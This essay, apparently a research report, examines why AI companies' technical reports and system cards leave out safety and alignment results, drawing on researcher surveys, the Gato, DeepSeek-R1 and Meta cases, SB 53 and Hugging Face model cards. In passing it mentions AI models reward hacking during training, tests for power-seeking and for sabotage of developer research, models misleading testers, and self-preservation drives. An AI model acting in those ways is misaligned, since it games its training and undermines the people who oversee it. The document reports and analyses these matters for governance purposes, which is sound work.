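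AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. As Portfolio also reports, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety.

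These figures are evidence against the idea that most researchers dismiss the risk, but they are imprecise. In the same survey, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Because the two events are similar, the 56-year gap shows that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

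The low response rate is another problem, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show whether worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply.

### A risk that few researchers name first

A team at University College London gives a much less alarming picture. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team thinks is the largest so far. The team wanted to know whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflected what researchers think. Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, according to Portfolio. One member of the team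 took the survey to suggest that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

The two surveys are compatible. Portfolio points out that a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, when asked for a number, and still think first of fake videos or lost jobs. Other answers to the AI Impacts survey support this. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

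Answers to the open question are probably better predictors of what goes into a report. An author writing a page on "broader impacts" also faces an open question, and is likely to write about whatever comes to mind first. That would produce a page on bias and misinformation even if the author, if asked, would have put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

The order of concerns may not have changed much since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most still thought the major risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. The poll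 is small, so it is weak evidence, but it took place after the summer's incidents, which might have been expected to make researchers rank loss of control higher.

### Do researchers know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The scale ran from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

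| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (very different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
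| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the reasoning behind ARC's test of GPT-4, and the Gopher paper discussed three methods of scalable oversight. A majority of these respondents would therefore have had trouble recognising the central idea in either discussion. (The abstract of the paper says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

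43% of these experts also did not know the term "empirical risk minimisation", a standard idea in machine-learning theory that means choosing the model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training data. Some of them surely used it every day without knowing the name. In the same way, a researcher may never have heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" and still understand that a machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off. 51% of the experts agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

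Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

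It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship during which Field carried out the survey. They know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job, so they may account for some of the correlation.

Field also had each participant read a short passage. Some read a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and others read a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of the passages. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's summary should have had more effect, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

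Many respondents had doubts that an introduction to the subject would not resolve. Only 27% thought that existing kinds of machine learning could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about according to 42%, and 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Many people evidently consider the subject legitimate but not urgent, and someone with that view could easily leave it out of a report on this year's model.

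This reason for silence has probably weakened, because researchers now expect advanced AI much sooner. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey thought machines would probably outperform people at every task by 2059, and respondents to the latest round put the date at 2042.

### Published research as a measure of interest

Researchers' papers show what they actually work on, which may differ from what they say in surveys. The hurried impact statements in NeurIPS papers from 2020 suggest that researchers had little interest in safety.

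Alignment's share of research would be a better measure of interest if people agreed on how to count it. One count of safety research at the leading companies searched titles for keywords and looked at the papers listed on company websites. A researcher pointed out that it had missed several Google DeepMind papers on interpretability. The count included Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but left out DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Its category for work on human feedback was so broad that it could include almost any post-training paper that talked about "aligning" a model. A company could therefore look more or less interested in alignment because of how it labels its work.

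The share would also imperfectly reflect what an individual thinks, because a person can want more safety research, as 72% of the AI Impacts respondents did, but prefer that others do it.

### The people who write the reports

Few of the people in these surveys write reports on frontier models. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. In Field's survey, industry respondents were more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and that category includes many firms that do not build frontier models.

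Evidence from inside the leading companies points to more concern, though it comes mostly from people who volunteered their views. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In September, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.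 So although some people at these companies are very worried, the interviews can't be used to estimate how many.

Jacob Coxon's testimony is more useful here because he did not work on safety. He spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, in which a model learns from a large mass of text, so his work was close to what a technical report describes. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo reports that his warning prompted others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up.

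If Coxon is right, the reticence described in 2022 persisted among people who by then knew the arguments and accepted them. Others followed him quickly, which suggests that some had been waiting for someone else to go first. But he was describing what people say to journalists. In a system card, it would be hard to tell whether the same caution came from the researchers or from company review.

Average opinion may matter less than the surveys suggest, because large teams write these reports and a team needs only one interested member to raise the subject. Suppose that 3% of researchers put existential risk first, as in the University College London survey, and that a company picks its authors at random. The chance that a report with *n* authors includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.97^*n*, which is 60% for 30 authors and 95% for 100. Companies don't hire at random, and a junior author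 may have no say over the contents. Still, the important question seems to be whether anyone interested in alignment has the job of writing about it. Irving, who co-wrote the Gopher paper, had earlier helped to propose debate, one of the alignment methods the paper discusses.

### What lack of interest can explain, by period

Many of the people who wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers were plausibly indifferent to alignment or unfamiliar with it, but that is not plausible for all the leaders. Dario Amodei already knew the arguments, so the GPT-3 paper's silence on misalignment needs another explanation, such as a belief that the model was too weak for the subject to matter. One participant in the 2022 forum discussion claimed that AI risk was not widely discussed inside OpenAI, even though worry about it had helped to inspire the company. This claim is secondhand, but it would fit a company where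 the leaders knew the arguments and most of the staff did not.

Lack of interest explains the reports from 2021 and 2022 better than it explains later ones, provided that it includes thinking of misalignment as a problem for later. The Gopher and Gato teams clearly knew the arguments, but apparently saw misalignment that way.

Researchers' general level of interest in alignment doesn't explain the change that came with GPT-4 in 2023. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys was no more worried that year than in 2022 or 2016, yet OpenAI brought in ARC to test the model for power-seeking. A few people at OpenAI and ARC cared enough to arrange the test, and they didn't need the rest of the field to agree.

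By 2026, all five of the large US developers reported some tests for misalignment. A shortage of interested people is a poor explanation for the gaps that remain at companies with specialist safety staff. It could be part of the reason DeepSeek and Z.ai published no such tests, but outsiders cannot check this because AI Impacts and the other survey teams have not reported results for individual companies.

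## What other causes are there, and which explanation fits best?

The best explanation depends on what is missing. US companies have openly said that some models and risks fall outside their reporting rules, which explains several of the best-known missing documents. Missing alignment material is harder to explain. A specialist gave a reason in only one case, citing division of labour. The history of DeepSeek's R1 paper suggests that a developer may add safety results simply because someone asks.

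### Who writes the safety section?

Large AI companies usually have separate teams for improving models and for studying their risks, so a capability team can finish a paper without help from alignment specialists.

This seems to have happened with Gato. When the paper came out in 2022, an online forum reader asked a member of DeepMind's safety team whether the team could have helped write the safety section. The team member replied that so many papers might be progress towards AGI that writing safety sections for all of them would be "a bad use of our time". They thought it better to improve general knowledge of safety and let each project write its own section. They would have been happy to talk to the Gato researchers if asked, and as far as they knew, the safety team had played no particular role in reviewing the paper.

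This evidence is unusually direct because the person explaining the gap could have helped fill it. They were clearly interested in alignment and did not mention any pressure from management. The Gato paper's page on AGI safety reported no tests and was written by people who mainly worked on something else.

The team member's argument is reasonable, because a small team that contributed to every paper would have little time for its own research. But a specialist could have helped without writing the section, for instance by taking an afternoon to suggest a test of whether unwanted behaviour carried over from one of Gato's tasks to another.

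The reply also relied on a judgement that Gato didn't matter much. The team member had only skimmed the paper, found the result unsurprising and did not think the system posed an existential risk. They said it would have been important to involve the safety team if it had. Another reader thought the paper had removed one of the last barriers to reaching AGI by scaling up. If safety specialists join only the projects that already look dangerous, the capability team has to recognise the danger first.

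This was one person's view, and DeepMind did not always work this way. Geoffrey Irving had brought his experience in alignment research to the Gopher paper only months earlier.

Division of labour can also mean that alignment material is published outside the model report. In 2025, DeepMind published its 45-page study of stealth and situational awareness separately from its Gemini report. Anyone who read only the Gemini report would have underestimated how much work DeepMind's specialists were doing.

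### Haste

Safety tests take time, and companies want to release their models before competitors do. Rushing is likely to make reports late or thin, or to limit them to an early version of the model. Some testers lacked time. ARC never had the final version of GPT-4, and the UK AI Security Institute could not finish its planned tests of Astra.

Haste is harder to prove from a late report alone. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes the reaction to the six-page card that Google published three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He said Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users. Google said any suggestion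 that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google published a fuller report in June, but readers still couldn't tell which explanation was right, because the extra tests might have been run before or after the release. Companies could settle such questions by giving the date of each test, which would reveal almost nothing to attackers or competitors.

Haste is a poor explanation for omissions that companies don't later correct. If Meta had only been short of time, it could have added the missing weapons and hacking results to its Llama 4 model card a few weeks later.

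### Deciding what needs a report

A company can also decide that a model does not need a report. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have prevented release. In defining GPT-4.1 as not frontier, OpenAI considered only how it compared with the reasoning models, and not its improvement over GPT-4o.

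Google's rule of one full report per model family has a similar weakness. Bankston worried that the rule would leave out versions that Google had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Definitions also determine which risks a report covers. The week it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework requires it to assess before a release. According to Samadi, persuasion had been GPT-4o's highest-scoring category and the reason for that model's overall rating of "medium". The removal is the most likely reason the GPT-5.5 card had no tests of manipulation.

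Once a framework leaves out a risk, nobody has to cut the subject from a report, because the authors have no reason to include it. But we still need to explain why the framework left it out. OpenAI might have dropped persuasion because the tests were poor, because it preferred to deal with the problem in another way, or because the scores were awkward. Kahn and Nolan report that some governance experts praised the revised framework's clarity and OpenAI's openness about its process, while others were alarmed.

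### Secrets, attackers and lawyers

Trade secrecy explains missing technical detail well, but it explains missing safety results poorly, because companies can disclose either without the other. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4's risky behaviour but kept the model's design secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 but reported no safety evaluations.

The two overlap in one case, when a developer explains why a model learned to cheat. The explanation may have to include the tasks and rewards used in training, which competitors would like to know about.

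Fear of helping attackers explains why OpenAI left attack details and the names of vulnerable software out of the Astra card. This concern applies more to misuse than to misalignment, because an account of how a model misled its testers would do little to help someone build a weapon.

It is hard to tell how much legal exposure affects what companies report, because they rarely publish their lawyers' advice. A company has a reason to be vague, since a detailed admission that its model is dangerous could help someone sue it after an accident. But it could look worse in court if it knew of a danger and kept quiet, so it also has a reason to publish a warning. SB 53 creates both incentives because it requires disclosure and penalises misleading statements.

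In the most relevant known example, authors removed a discussion of copyright and privacy law from a Google paper but kept the finding that had prompted it. Legal caution might therefore lead to reports with many results and broad warnings but little explanation of what the results mean.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should be missing | What should still appear | What would count against it |
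|---|---|---|---|
| Communications pressure | Unflattering findings about the product on sale | Impressive abilities, general warnings about AI | Frank accounts of the company's own failures |
| Lack of interest | Misalignment, where few staff care about it | Risks the authors do care about, such as bias | Gaps at companies with large safety teams |
| Division of labour | Alignment material in technical reports | The same material in system cards or separate papers | Silence in everything the company publishes |
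| Haste | Results on release day | The same results some weeks later | Gaps that never close |
| Trade secrecy | Training data, model size, training methods | Safety results | A developer that shares its methods but not its safety results |
| Fear of helping attackers | Test questions, details of attacks | Scores, numbers of attempts, marked redactions | Missing results on misalignment |
| Legal exposure | Specific admissions, comments on what a result means | Broad warnings, whatever the law requires | Detailed admissions that no law required |
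| Narrow definitions | Reports on minor or internal models, risks outside the framework | Full coverage of flagships and listed risks | Gaps in a flagship's report on a listed risk |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and the apparent cause can be the result of a less visible one. For example, a company may adopt a narrow definition because its lawyers prefer it. The best way to separate the causes would be to compare two reports that differ in only one respect. No such pair exists, but DeepSeek's two accounts of R1 come fairly close.

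### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek's first report on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, had no safety evaluations. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which has an ethics and safety statement.

The statement warns that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. It adds that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections. A supplement reports how R1 did on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's safety was moderate on its own, roughly the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and "superior"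 when combined with a separate risk control system. The higher rating may not apply to people who download R1, because they can run it without that system.

The reviewers seem to have caused at least part of this change. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to their comments by clarifying several points, including the model's safety and the kinds of training data. The team also toned down language that made the model sound human. Lack of space can't explain why the safety results were missing in January, since DeepSeek's own report could have been any length. Trade secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek had already published the model and much of its method.

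But other things besides the reviewers also changed between January and September. DeepSeek had eight more months to run tests. R1 had also become famous, so the company had more to gain from looking responsible. And DeepSeek chose to submit its work. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls it rare for an AI company to let outside scientists question its models in this way, and a company willing to do that may have been ready to disclose more anyway.

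Peer review added less about alignment. The ethics and safety statement is about misuse, and the closest the paper comes to misalignment is a passage on reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The revised technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that reward hacking becomes more likely as training goes on if another model, rather than fixed rules, assigns the rewards. DeepSeek therefore limited that kind of training to a few hundred steps. But the report presents reward hacking as an obstacle to scaling up the method and does not connect it to safety.

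The credits in *DeepSeek-R1* may help explain this. They describe the core authors' work on the algorithm, rewards, data and computing system, but do not mention safety. More than 100 other contributors have no stated role, and some of them may have worked on safety. Still, the project's leaders apparently worked on other things, which would fit either division of labour or a shortage of specialists.

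Reviewers also accept reports with some gaps. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay on the *Nature* version, calls its safety evaluation very thorough but criticizes it for using only static tests, whereas real attackers keep looking for new methods. It also says the main text describes the training data in a single sentence, although the supplementary material runs to 83 pages.

DeepSeek still published no tests for more severe dangers with its V4 model in 2026. The R1 supplement didn't include such tests either, so DeepSeek didn't necessarily become less open. But one round of review evidently did not make the company's reporting as thorough as the fuller US reports.

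### Meta's two reports

Meta's reporting changed more than DeepSeek's. Its 2025 card for Llama 4 had one page on severe risks. Its 2026 report on Muse Spark is the most expansive of the eight documents Samadi compared, and includes scorecards, confidence intervals, appendices and a log of changes.

Meta presented the Muse Spark report as the evidence for its decision to launch the model. It wrote that the model's chemistry and biology abilities had probably reached a high-risk category before safeguards were added, and that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level for use in Meta AI, its assistant.

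Too much changed between the two reports to isolate one cause. Muse Spark was a more capable model, so Meta had more worrying results to explain. Meta assessed Muse Spark for a product that it controls and can add filters to, whereas anyone can download Llama 4 and run it without filters. SB 53 had taken effect in the meantime, and safety experts had criticised the Llama 4 card. Meta also organised the new report around its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which provided a list of questions to answer.

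The comparison still counts against some explanations. Lack of interest, for example, does not easily explain why the Llama 4 card omits results on weapons and hacking, because Meta said that it had run those tests. Communications staff or lawyers may have objected to publishing the results. Meta may also have been reluctant to draw attackers' attention to a model that it could no longer withdraw. Or it may have thought the results too unremarkable to include.

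It is also hard to believe that communications staff at Meta could block all bad news in 2026, since the company said its new model was probably high-risk before safeguards. But this admission also advertises the model's power, and it came with a reassuring conclusion. The 21 pages on loss of control are better evidence, because tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's research are unlikely to attract customers.

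### Before and after SB 53

A lack of legal requirements does not seem to be the main cause of the omissions. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, between the Future of Life Institute's editions of December 2025 and July 2026, but of the seven companies in both, only Meta began to report tests on a danger it had not covered before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been publishing results on weapons, hacking and misalignment before they had to.

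xAI's largest improvement in the institute's count also came too early for the law to explain it easily. The Grok 4 card came out before California had enacted SB 53. The Grok 4.1 card followed about six weeks before the law took effect, when xAI knew what was coming and could have been preparing. The law was in force by the time of the much fuller Grok 4.6 documentation, but xAI's models were also more capable by then and rival companies had been publishing long cards for more than a year.

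The law is more likely to have affected which models get a report. It defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used in training, so a company can no longer avoid reporting on a model by pointing to a stronger one of its own. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but in 2026 it published documents on the smaller GPT-6 models and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. However, it had included the small o4-mini in a system card two days after releasing GPT-4.1, so its practice was already inconsistent before the law. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the law covers a model, because companies such as OpenAI often keep the amount of computation secret.

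DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are based outside California, did not change. This would fit with the law having made a difference in the United States, but only one US company changed between the last two editions, which is far too few to measure an effect.

Other pressures grew during these months, such as approaching EU fines and more poor grades from the AI Safety Index. SB 53 may do more to keep companies publishing reports than it did to get them started, but nobody will know unless a company tries to cut back.

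### The developer predicts the wording

All these cases involve a handful of companies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers far more models, but in much less depth. The researchers searched the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for safety-related words. All 500 models were open-weight (available for anyone to download and run).

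Almost all of the models (498) had a card of some kind, and 376 had fields specifically for safety. Terms about information security appeared in the documentation of 288 models, and terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appeared for 256. Bias, which dominated the safety pages of the papers from 2020 to 2022, came third with 183.

The researchers also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these safety terms its documentation contained. The developer mattered much more. Documentation for Meta and Google models tended to contain many safety terms, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers grouped the cards by textual similarity, several developers' cards formed their own clusters.

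If companies wrote cards to meet readers' needs, the most widely used models should have the fullest cards, because more people depend on them. The clusters suggest instead that each company has a house style and that staff probably start a new card from an old one. The 500 cards are therefore not independent of each other, and a few choices about templates could account for much of the pattern.

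But a template does not show why the company chose it. A safety team might have written it, or lawyers who wanted a warning on record, or an engineer who copied another company's headings. In each case, the developer's cards would look alike.

Lawyers may be part of the explanation. Only 106 of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do, and all 106 also stated their licence. Meta puts usage restrictions into its own licence for the Llama models, so its legal and safety material comes together. But Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen that the Qwen model cards do not mention, so having a policy doesn't guarantee that it will appear in the card.

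Word count is also a poor measure of a card's quality. The researchers complain that safety sections often contain general statements, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without explaining what anyone tested. A card with one detailed test could therefore score lower than a card with ten vague warnings.

### Which explanation fits which omission

Narrow definitions are the best explanation when a minor, preview or internal model has no report at all. We can be highly confident of this because OpenAI has said so about GPT-4.1 and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and Google has said so about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies' reasons for choosing those definitions are much less certain.

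Trade secrecy explains missing details of a model's size, data and training just as convincingly, since OpenAI gave it as a reason. Fear of helping attackers probably explains most of the missing test questions and attack details in the fuller reports. Neither explains why a company would not state how many times it ran a test or what score would have worried it. STREAM asks for most of this information. The companies that omit it have rarely explained why, and they may never have had to provide it.

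The most likely explanation for the missing alignment material in papers up to 2022 is a combination of division of labour and a belief that misalignment was a problem for later. The Gato exchange supports both, because the specialist had other priorities and didn't consider the system dangerous. Confidence is moderate, since few other authors from that period have explained what they left out.

Communications pressure and legal caution best fit cases where a company softens its wording or does not publish results it has. There is good evidence that wording was softened at Google in 2020, but the evidence for later reports on new models is thin, and the missing Llama 4 results could have other causes.

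The gaps at DeepSeek and Z.ai are the hardest to explain. Both companies share a great deal of technical information, so secrecy is an unlikely reason, and the gaps have lasted too long for haste to explain them. A shortage of specialists is plausible. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that hardly anyone in a position to insist on the tests has asked for them. The R1 paper supports the second explanation, though it is only one case. That explanation would also account for why so many different motives seem to fit the same omissions, since a company that faces no consequences for leaving something out needs very little reason to do so.
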